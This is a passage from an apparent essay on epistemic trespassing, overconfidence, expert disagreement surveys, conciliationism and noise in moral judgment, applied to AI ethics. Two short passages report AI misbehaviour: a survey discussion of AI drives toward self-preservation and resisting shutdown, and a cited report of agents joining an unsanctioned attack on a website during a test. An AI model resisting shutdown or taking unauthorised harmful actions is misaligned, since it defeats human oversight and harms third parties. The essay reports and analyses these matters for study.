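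Engineers at the workshops also defended their own judgments. One said that "ethics is subjective", which implies that moral philosophers have no relevant expertise. Others said that a question was a policy decision or that the legal team would need to weigh in. Lange and colleagues class such remarks as deflecting responsibility, but by Ballantyne's standard they could be proper modesty, probably depending on whether the engineer then asks the lawyers.

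The co-facilitator provided what Ballantyne calls an easement, after the legal right to cross someone else's land. Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that they do so with experts from the other field, who can check their answers. But a trespasser may not know how to choose a good expert. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that when laypeople try to judge which of two experts to trust, they are doing something very like trespassing.

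Learning the other field carries a different risk. Lange and colleagues report that facilitators who knew the technology well could accept the engineers' assumptions without questioning them.

### How firm are the boundaries?

Many fields overlap and competence comes in degrees, though Ballantyne's metaphor suggests fields with fences around them. An estate agent who has seen many sales may notice a mistake in a client's mortgage documents, and the lender should take her seriously. A haematologist in charge of a patient may reject an oncologist's advice to do a bone marrow transplant because the patient is too poorly nourished for one.

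People who know one field can comment on another without special justification, as long as they keep to what the two fields share. A hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about the legal criteria for brain death, but not about ventilator settings. Likewise, a statistician with no training in psychiatry can say that the London chatbot trial was too small.

If this is right, crossing into another field is justified more often than Ballantyne allows. The argument is weaker for many AI questions, because machine learning and moral philosophy overlap much less than haematology and oncology do.

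In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley also think that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they add that a justified trespasser must know how and to whom to defer, which means taking experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. So an engineer who reasons well about fairness but ignores what lawyers have written about it would still be at fault.

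DiPaolo (2022) argues instead that trespassing is wrong because it abuses the authority of experts and neglects the vulnerability of novices. Ballantyne's argument applies to people who recognise that they are trespassing, whereas DiPaolo's also covers those who don't admit it. The two accounts also seem to differ about private opinions. If a famous computer scientist privately believes that therapy chatbots are harmless, Ballantyne would say that she is too confident, but she has not misled anyone. If she says so on television, viewers may believe her because of her reputation in another field. DiPaolo's account therefore applies more to asserting a view in public than to being confident in it.

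In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that anyone can say who the trespassers are, because experts in a field mostly certify each other. This usually works, but sometimes a group claims a subject without having expertise in it, which he calls epistemic squatting. His examples include a school of macroeconomists who cited each other and won Nobel Prizes even though, he says, their models bore little resemblance to reality. The problem may be worse in philosophy, where it is harder to test who is right and where the order in which trained philosophers read cases can change their verdicts.

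Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores the benefits of trespassing. Outsiders bring new ideas. Researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make people more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group thought of more novel solutions for the other groups than for its own. Outsiders can also force experts to improve, as Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. And outsiders are freer to contradict a consensus. The journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when health authorities still advised against them.

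Smith picked these successes afterwards, just as Ballantyne picked Pauling's failure, so their examples don't show how often trespassers are right. And the roofers' ideas were more novel, but not necessarily better.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They did about as well outside their specialities as inside them, which counts against the idea that outsiders are always worse judges. But political events are hard for anyone to predict, so experts may have a much larger advantage on questions like whether vitamin C cures colds.

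### Shallow knowledge can feel like understanding

Trespassers may not notice that they lack expertise. Ballantyne explains this by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something are also bad at recognising that they are bad at it. In experiments Kruger and Dunning published in 1999, people who scored around the 12th percentile on tests of humour, grammar and logic placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd.

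Ignorance doesn't explain all of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they score. Most people rate themselves above average, and someone with a very low score has much more room to guess too high than too low. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested the intelligence of 929 people and found little left to explain once they allowed for these two effects.

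In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning describe a survey of trust in scientists on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and nuclear power. Distrust was much more common among people who knew little about how the scientific method limits what scientists can claim. That fits the idea that ignorance makes people overconfident, but a survey can't show which caused which.

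Other experiments give more direct evidence that people overrate their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked 16 Yale graduate students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and the same happened with 33 undergraduates.

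Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent for facts such as the names of capital cities, for procedures, and for the plots of films. The illusion seems to be strongest for how things work, and many empirical premises about AI concern how things work. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day could easily overestimate how well she understands why it answers as it does, although these experiments did not test that.

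Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) reported in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* that discovering one's ignorance also makes one's opinions more moderate. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their positions on policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After trying to explain step by step how some of the policies would work, they rated their understanding lower, and their positions moved slightly towards the middle of the scale. In a second experiment, people who only listed reasons for their positions did not become more moderate.

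Later attempts to repeat this failed. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and ran a version of the third with 343. Participants again said they understood the policies less well than they had thought, but their positions did not become less extreme.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes people will give up a stance once they see how little they know. But keeping the stance isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who opposes a flat tax because she thinks the rich should pay a larger share of their income doesn't need to know how the tax office would administer it. The same may be true of someone who opposes therapy chatbots because she thinks patients are owed human attention. But if she opposes them because she thinks they make patients worse, she should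 become less confident when she finds she can't explain how.

In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 501 American adults about genetically modified food, asked how well they understood it, and tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed the food, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood it. The pattern was similar in a further study in the United States, France and Germany. It was also similar for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

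The study does not show that ignorance causes opposition, or that every opponent is ignorant. The test measured scientific knowledge, which matters for the claim that the food is unsafe but much less for an objection to patents on seeds. The result is also harder to apply to AI ethics. Scientists widely agree that genetically modified food is safe to eat, but many AI questions have no such consensus against which to judge people with extreme views.

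### Does study change people's views?

Trying and failing to explain a policy takes a few minutes and teaches people nothing new about it. Participants in deliberative polls come closer to studying an issue. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating. If support for a rule rises 12 points among the participants and 5 points in the control group, deliberation probably accounts for about 7 points of the participants' rise.

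Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers a poll in which nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered how proactive and how human-like AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should be. Another 1,033 people were in control groups.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The national and Colorado control groups had 273 and 67 people. A random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 points on a single percentage, so only a large shift among the Colorado participants would be clear.

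A larger forum followed in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During deliberation, they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalised an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than make assumptions.

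The lab's account gives no percentages, so it does not show how many people changed their minds or by how much. Companies that develop or use AI agents, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on the forum and would presumably welcome public support for riskier uses. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

The participants did not settle on a simple yes or no. "Agents may handle my money if I approve each payment" is more precise than "agents may handle my money", and someone could be confident of the first while doubting the second. So study may change what people are confident about, even if it does not make them less confident overall. A deliberative poll can't show by itself that the new view is better, since people may have just adopted the briefing's assumptions.

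Forecasting tournaments have a clearer test of whether people are improving. Participants give probabilities for events such as elections or wars, often update them as news comes in, and receive scores once the outcome is known. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

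This rule rewards people for reporting their real credence. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. If she reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. If she exaggerates and reports 1, her expected score is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. The rule therefore penalizes the kind of exaggerated certainty that may help a pundit get on television.

Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes (2019) found in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* that taking part in forecasting tournaments made people's political attitudes more moderate. This is more encouraging than the failed replications on explaining policies, perhaps because forecasters repeatedly practise considering how they might be wrong. But people who stay in a tournament may be unusually willing to change their minds, so others may not respond the same way.

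Tournaments also offer some evidence that skills can transfer between subjects. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave some forecasters less than an hour of training in general methods of probabilistic reasoning. Over four years of tournaments on a wide range of political and economic questions, the trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than an untrained group. Ballantyne may therefore be too pessimistic about general skills, though an improvement of this size would not make up for missing most of another field's evidence.

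Tournament organisers can only score forecasts on questions with checkable answers, such as whether another state will ban AI therapy by a given date. They can't score an answer to whether a clinic owes each patient a human therapist. Forecasting practice can therefore improve people's judgment of empirical premises, but it gives them no feedback on normative ones.

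## How much do experts disagree, and should that lower anyone's confidence?

Nobody can score answers to normative questions, but researchers can ask well-informed people what they think. A newcomer has some reason to trust those people if they mostly agree. If they are split, she has some reason to doubt anyone, including herself, who sounds certain.

### Philosophers on meat, abortion and conscious machines

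Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is wrong to eat meat, so their answers give a rough idea of whether long study leads to agreement. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed in late 2020. Of those who answered the question, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. Among specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong in general, 49% did. The survey included only about 360 of these specialists, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

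Bourget and Chalmers compare this with a study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat as morally bad. So ethicists may be somewhat more critical of eating meat than other philosophers, but they are still far from agreeing. Neither survey shows that studying ethics changed anyone's mind, since people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

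Philosophers agree much more about some other practices. In the PhilPapers survey, 82% thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances and 13% did not, while 75% thought capital punishment impermissible and 18% thought it permissible. Yet they share no moral theory, since 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some choosing more than one. People can evidently reach the same verdict from different moral theories, so the verdict depends less on any one of them. However, philosophers also tend to have similar politics, with 53% favouring socialism and 30% capitalism. If their politics explains their view of capital punishment, their agreement is weaker evidence that the view is correct.

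They also seem to change their minds slowly. Among people who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. These are net changes, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

About 1,100 philosophers answered a question about which groups include conscious members. Only 3% included the AI systems of 2020, while 82% ruled them out. For future AI systems, 39% said yes, 27% said no, and the remaining third gave neither answer. The share who said yes was slightly lower for flies, at 35%, and much higher for fish, at 65%.

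### Forecasts of conscious AI

Those answers predate ChatGPT, and a yes or no doesn't show how sure someone is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports probabilities instead, from a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The survey covered AI systems with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. The researchers' median probability was 1% that such a system already existed, 25% that one would exist by 2034, and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were similar, at 5%, 30% and 60%.

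The researchers' answers varied widely. Their estimates for 2034 had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. Their mean estimate for 2024 was 12%, far above the median, so a minority must have thought there was a substantial chance that conscious AI already existed.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) put similar questions to 67 people in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The median probability was 90% that a computer could have subjective experience in principle, 20% that such a system would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad told respondents to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, which should have lowered the estimates. But they recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and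 they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think such minds are likely or important.

All three surveys suggest that informed people doubted the AI systems of their day were conscious but took seriously the possibility that later ones would be. They agreed less about what to do. Of the researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed, 68% wanted developers to introduce safeguards now, and 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate AI with subjective experience. But they split 41% to 40% on whether governments should regulate it immediately. Caviola and Saad's participants disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, and whether a moratorium on creating them until 2040 would be wise.

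Such disagreements partly reflect rival theories of consciousness. The Digital Consciousness Model is an attempt to combine those theories in one estimate. But people could agree on how likely a system is to be conscious and still disagree about how much protection it deserves.

### Bioethicists and AI researchers

Bioethicists were advising hospitals and governments on contested questions long before there were AI ethicists. In *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) surveyed 824 bioethicists in the United States. Of these, 87% thought abortion permissible, 59% thought clinicians may help patients end their lives on request, and only 15% thought it permissible to pay people for organs such as kidneys.

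In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare these results with their own survey of 200 scholars. Their respondents probably included more people from outside the United States, but 78% of them also thought abortion permissible. They agreed most strongly that patients may refuse beneficial treatment, which 95% accepted. They were more divided about biomedical research on great apes, which 33% considered permissible and 52% did not.

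Bioethicists can also agree on a claim but disagree about the reason for it. Nearly all of Pierson and colleagues' respondents thought blindness is a disadvantage, but 59% thought it would be one even in a justly designed society, while 40% blamed the way society is designed.

Some of the disagreement comes from commitments people bring to the subject. In Räsänen and colleagues' survey, about 60% of theists denied that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. For voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75% and 4%. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists' broader normative commitments predicted their views on particular issues. If someone's view depends on whether God exists, reading more bioethics may do little to change it.

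AI researchers are divided about their own industry's conduct too. A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024, and its first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), concluded that researchers "do not speak with one voice". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a quarter of those surveyed thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted either a right to opt out or a requirement to get the creator's explicit permission first. Researchers in industry, whose employers would have to get that permission, chose the stricter requirement almost as often as academics did (43% versus 47%).

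In a separate British poll, 37% of the public wanted explicit permission. That is a smaller share than among the researchers, but 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding those answers, about half of the public and nearly half of the researchers wanted explicit permission.

### Why do experts disagree about catastrophe?

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These findings are compatible because someone can think a risk deserves concern without worrying about it most. In Field's survey, 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least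 a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

Field found that experts' opinions clustered into two views. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people can always turn off a badly behaved system and that the risks are overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Most of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Of those who knew the literature on supervising very capable AI, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

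The evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already fear a catastrophe are also more likely to read about it. Field gave participants a few pages to read and their views barely changed, though that may be too little reading to test the idea. The safety researchers, who made up less than a tenth of the sample, knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others, so each side could accuse the other of judging questions outside its expertise.

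### Disputes that events can settle

Time may resolve some disagreements that research has not. The eight experts Ethics Unwrapped cited gave their predictions in February 2026, in The New York Times' *Where Is A.I. Taking Us?* Eight people can't represent a profession, and the newspaper seems to have chosen them for variety. In *Where is AI headed?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a member of the group, described himself as one of its sceptics. He also noted that all eight expected AI to have a big impact on coding.

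They disagreed more about science. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said AI was really bad at coming up with entirely new ideas. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, expected that within five years it would clearly contribute at the cutting edge of several sciences. Nine months later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The problem is central to theoretical computer science and had been unsolved since the late 1970s. The proofs show that Frosst's general claim was wrong, at least for mathematics. His narrower prediction, that people who expect AI to create new medicines autonomously will probably be disappointed, is still open.

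Frosst and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also disagreed about whether AI is autonomous. Frosst called the idea a misconception because, he said, today's systems match patterns and do not think. Harari said AI is an agent that can make decisions by itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an unsanctioned attack on the website Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The dispute is partly about what "autonomous" means. Harari was right if it means acting in ways that nobody instructed, but the attack does not settle whether AI is autonomous in the sense of thinking as people do.

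Most of the other predictions are for 2030 or later. Some of the disagreements will remain after those dates because they are partly about values. Frosst said chatbots are no substitute for human therapists, while the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell expected some people to benefit a lot from using them as therapists.

### The case for splitting the difference

According to the argument for waiting, one should be less confident because informed people disagree. Conciliationism, the view that one must lower one's confidence when an epistemic peer disagrees, would justify that inference. An epistemic peer is someone about equally well placed to answer the question at hand, though not necessarily equally clever. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, points out that a professional mathematician is no more likely than anyone else to be right about 4 × 12.

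The best-known example comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). In Cosker-Rowland's version, friends are splitting a restaurant bill. One diner calculates in her head that everyone owes $35, but a friend who has been just as good at mental arithmetic for twenty years gets $40. The diner should apparently stop believing that the answer is $35 until somebody checks. She may have done the sum correctly, but she would probably feel just as sure if she had made a mistake.

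The number of people on each side also matters. If twenty other diners had done the sum and nineteen of them had also got $35, she could reasonably conclude that the one who got $40 had made the mistake.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends an especially strict form of conciliationism, in which people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. He thinks favouring oneself has absurd results. Suppose two equally good judges disagree about who won ten close races, and one of them gives herself a 70% chance of being right each time. She should then expect to have been right in seven of the ten. That would be evidence that she is the better judge, even though she never checked any of the results.

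### The case for standing firm

According to the steadfast view, people may sometimes remain as confident as they were despite such disagreement. Thomas Kelly argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that this depends on how well each person has judged the evidence. If the diner added up the bill correctly, the figures on it still support $35, whatever her friend says. In later work he allowed that a peer's opinion is also evidence, but only part of the total. If opinions were all that counted, two people who badly misread a study and gave its conclusion credences of 0.7 and 0.9 could make 0.8 reasonable just by comparing views. But if the study supports only 0.2, both would still be too confident at 0.8.

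Someone who has misjudged the evidence also thinks she has judged it well, so Kelly's view may correctly describe who is justified without helping either diner work out which of them it is.

David Enoch objects in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) that people cannot treat themselves as one measuring instrument among others. Someone deciding what to believe has to reason from her own point of view. If she has good reason to believe a claim, another person's denial of it is some evidence that the other person has made a mistake. But the other person can reason the same way about her, so it is hard to see how the disagreement favours either of them.

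In the PhilPapers survey, 70% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% rejected it. If the majority is right, a peer's dissent doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly, which may help the steadfast side. The dissent can still be a reason to check, since one of the two is wrong even if both are rational.

### Does conciliationism defeat itself?

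Kelly and Enoch are presumably as well placed as Christensen and Elga to judge how people should respond to disagreement. So a conciliationist who knows that Kelly and Enoch reject conciliationism should, by her own principle, become less confident in it. If she loses enough confidence, she should stop following it. A steadfast philosopher doesn't have this problem, because she may keep her view while others reject it.

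Elga replied in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) that conciliationism should make an exception for itself. He argues that this isn't arbitrary, because every fundamental rule for forming beliefs needs such an exception. A rule that sometimes required people to follow a rival rule instead would be contradictory, just as a magazine that rates magazines would contradict itself if it recommended trusting another magazine's conflicting ratings.

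Christensen responds differently in *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013). He accepts that conciliationists should sometimes doubt conciliationism, but argues that a principle can be correct even when people have good reason to be unsure of it. This reply seems more honest about the disagreement, though it leaves conciliationists unsure how far to follow their own advice.

The objection weakens conciliationism as a complete theory more than it weakens the argument for waiting. Someone could be 60% confident that disagreement matters and still think it wise to be less certain about therapy chatbots. But the objection does show that she can't treat the need for uncertainty as the one claim beyond doubt.

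### Are moral opponents peers?

Even committed conciliationists can dismiss people who are not their peers, and Elga thinks many moral opponents are not. To decide whether someone is a peer on abortion, one should set aside one's own reasoning about abortion and look at how reliable the person otherwise seems. But opponents on abortion usually disagree about much else, such as whether human beings have souls and how important rights are. Each side thinks the other is mistaken about many of these related questions, so neither has reason to regard the other as equally likely to be right about abortion.

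The theists and atheists Räsänen and colleagues discuss fit this description well. So do Field's two clusters, since people who think AI is a mere tool disagree with the other cluster about self-preservation and off switches as well as catastrophe.

Cosker-Rowland replies that many moral opponents agree about far more than they dispute. People on both sides of the abortion debate think that slavery and torturing innocent people for fun are wrong. Some disagreements are also fairly isolated. For example, people who share nearly all their moral views and respect each other's judgment still disagree about animals. Disagreement about the moral status of AI may be similarly isolated. Of Field's experts, 57% agreed that some present or future AIs may have welfare that people should care about, and this belief had little correlation with their other beliefs about AI.

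Elga's criterion also has the uncomfortable consequence that the more two people disagree, the less either has to listen to the other. A person could dismiss her critics and keep all her opinions on the grounds that the critics reject so many of them.

Some philosophers treat disagreement about fundamental moral beliefs, the ones that people don't derive from other moral beliefs, as a special case. According to Cosker-Rowland, Katia Vavova argues that when two people's basic moral intuitions differ, neither has a positive reason to think the other is a peer, so neither has to give way. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reverses the burden of proof. He thinks that if someone has no more reason to suspect an error in another mind than in her own, the disagreement should leave her neutral, at least temporarily. To keep her view on his approach, she needs a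 reason to think the other person is worse placed to judge, even if she has no positive reason to think that person is a peer.

Applied strictly, Sidgwick's test could undermine nearly every moral principle. Some able philosophers have been egoists, who deny that anyone has a basic reason to help other people. Few people would treat that disagreement as a reason to suspend judgment on whether to help a drowning child.

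Kieran Setiya raises a similar worry with an imaginary community of people who are as intelligent and well informed as we are but think it right to kill innocent people brutally for entertainment. Surely their disagreement gives us no reason to doubt that such killing is wrong. Cosker-Rowland agrees but thinks this doesn't refute conciliationism, because being right about ordinary facts is no sign of being right about morality, so we have no reason to regard these people as moral peers.

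A test that disqualifies opponents should not also disqualify people on one's own side. Ben Sherman argues that most opponents of same-sex marriage are not the peers of its supporters, because their beliefs are dogmatic, defend the status quo and reflect bias. Cosker-Rowland objects that many supporters are dogmatic too, and that opposing the status quo does not make anyone more reliable.

On factual questions, people can often avoid these problems by asking who has the better record. Weather forecasters earn trust when their forecasts come true, but nobody can check moral predictions that way. Some philosophers conclude that disagreement threatens moral beliefs much more than factual ones. Cosker-Rowland cites a reply by Jason Decker and Daniel Groll, who argue that factual questions can face the same problem. Young-earth creationists reject both the scientific age of the Earth and the authority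 of the scientists who estimate it, and no test of expertise would satisfy everyone. If knowledge required agreement on how to identify the experts, nobody would know that the Earth is millions of years old.

Others object that people should work out moral questions for themselves instead of deferring. But conciliationism, as Cosker-Rowland defines it, only requires people to hold their own moral views less firmly, not to adopt a stranger's. Becoming less sure may be how they start to understand the question better.

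### How much division is enough?

Cosker-Rowland counts opinion as substantially divided when peers split between 40–60 and 60–40. On this view, people should suspend judgment if the two sides are also about equally confident. The table applies this rough threshold to the surveys, leaving out respondents who took neither side.

| Question | Respondents | Yes | No | Yes, among those who took a side |
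|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is eating meat permissible? | Philosophers | 48% | 45% | 52% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Philosophers | 82% | 13% | 86% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | Philosophers | 18% | 75% | 19% |
| Are some AI systems of 2020 conscious? | Philosophers | 3% | 82% | 4% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Philosophers | 39% | 27% | 59% |
| Should governments regulate AI with subjective experience now? | AI researchers | 41% | 40% | 51% |
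| Is research on great apes permissible? | Bioethicists | 33% | 52% | 39% |

The questions about meat, future AI consciousness and immediate regulation fall inside the range, and the question about research on great apes falls just outside it. Most philosophers agree with someone who thinks first-trimester abortion is permissible, so the disagreement among them gives her little reason to doubt her view. A philosopher who thinks it is wrong has more reason to doubt her view than she would if her colleagues were evenly split, unless she can explain why most of them are mistaken.

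How much disagreement there is depends on who counts as a peer. Cosker-Rowland notes that the American public is split almost evenly on abortion, so the issue looks contested if ordinary citizens count as peers, and much less so if only philosophers or bioethicists do. Pierson and colleagues found that American bioethicists are far less diverse than the country's population, so their agreement could come from expertise or from similar people making similar mistakes.

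Counting how many experts hold a view also exaggerates how much independent checking has taken place. A thousand philosophers who learned the arguments from the same few papers have done less independent checking than a thousand diners who each added up the bill. Only 23% of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed their survey, and about 8% of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues contacted completed theirs, so those who replied may not be typical.

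Study might still justify confidence. Cosker-Rowland describes a philosopher at the forefront of a debate who knows every argument, has published her own, and has an answer to each objection that even her critics consider reasonable. She may be justified in thinking that no peer disagrees with her. People advised to study first would then have a clear goal. But the standard is very high, and specialists in normative ethics are split nearly evenly over meat, which suggests that several people could meet it and still disagree.

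Suspending judgment may also limit what a person is permitted to do. Under the principle of moral caution, for example, someone who is unsure whether an act is seriously wrong, but knows that refraining is not wrong, must refrain.

### Averaging two credences

Someone who thinks in credences, or degrees of belief, can make smaller adjustments than someone who only chooses between believing a claim and suspending judgment. Suppose two people have studied the same evidence on whether a chatbot helps patients, and their credences are 0.9 and 0.3. The arithmetic mean is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

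They could instead take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.9 becomes 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.3 becomes 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(9 × 3/7) ≈ 1.96, which converts back to a probability of 1.96/2.96 ≈ 0.66.

The geometric method gives more weight to people who are nearly certain. If the first person moved from 0.9 to 0.99, the arithmetic mean would rise to only 0.65, but the geometric method would give 0.87. That is reasonable if her near-certainty comes from very strong evidence, but dangerous if she is overconfident. If one person's credence is exactly 0, the result is also 0, unless the other's is exactly 1, in which case the method gives no answer.

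Arithmetic averaging makes sense for someone who thinks one of the two experts has judged the evidence correctly but has no idea which. She gives each a 50% chance of being right, so her own credence should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

The arithmetic mean also gives consistent results when people divide a claim into parts. Suppose the first person splits her 0.9 into 0.5 that the chatbot helps a little and 0.4 that it helps a lot, and the second splits 0.3 into 0.1 and 0.2. The arithmetic means of the parts are 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 0.60, the mean for the whole claim. Averaging the odds of each part separately gives 0.25 and 0.29, which add up to 0.54, but averaging the odds for the whole claim gives 0.66.

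The main argument for the geometric method is that it gives the same answer whether people average before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose a trial produces a result that is four times as likely if the chatbot helps as if it doesn't. Both people should multiply their odds by four, which raises their credences to 0.97 and 0.63. The geometric method gives 0.89 in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 0.80 if they average after the trial and 0.86 if they average before it, and it seems odd that the order should matter.

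Defenders of the arithmetic mean can answer that the two people no longer deserve equal weight after the trial. The first person gave the result a higher probability than the second did, so she is now more likely to be the one who judged the evidence correctly. Adjusting the weights to about 66% and 34% gives 0.86 in either order.

Both averaging methods can go wrong when people have separate evidence. If two people start from even odds and each reaches a credence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) through an independent study, their combined evidence supports odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a credence of about 0.99. Any average would leave them at 0.9. If their credences were instead 0.9 and 0.3, the same calculation would give about 0.79, higher than either average.

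The argument from new evidence is weaker for normative premises. People rarely agree on how strongly a new argument supports a moral claim, though they can often agree on how strongly a trial result supports a medical one.

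## How consistent are moral judgments, including those of trained philosophers?

Averaging two people's credences makes sense only if each person has a fairly settled credence. The fourth step in the argument for waiting is that first judgments are unstable. If that is right, each person's own judgments vary, in addition to differing from their peers' judgments, so people may not have settled credences to average.

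### Noise and bias

In the book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish two kinds of error. Bias is an average error in one direction, and noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same case. Suppose 10% of patients will stop using a therapy chatbot within a month, and three analysts predict 6%, 12% and 15%. Their errors are −4, 2 and 5 points, which average 1, so the bias is 1. The errors differ from that average by −5, 1 and 4, and the mean of the squares of these differences is 14. That is noise², and the two parts add up to the mean squared error:

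mean squared error = bias² + noise² = 1 + 14 = 15.

Correcting the bias would hardly help these analysts, since nearly all of their error is noise.

Ethics usually has no agreed true value from which to measure errors. According to Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023), the book says that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments for this reason. But anyone can measure noise without knowing the right answer by asking several people about the same case. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* gives the example of an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters' judgments of the same case to vary by about 10%. They actually varied by about 55%.

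Imagine three reviewers who rate the ethical acceptability of three AI projects from 1 to 7:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Reviewer B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer C | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.33 |

The ratings of Project 1 differ from its average by −1, 1 and 0, so their mean squared difference is 0.67. For Projects 2 and 3 it is 2.67 and 0.67. The average of these three numbers is noise², which is 1.33. It has two parts:

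noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² = 0.22 + 1.11.

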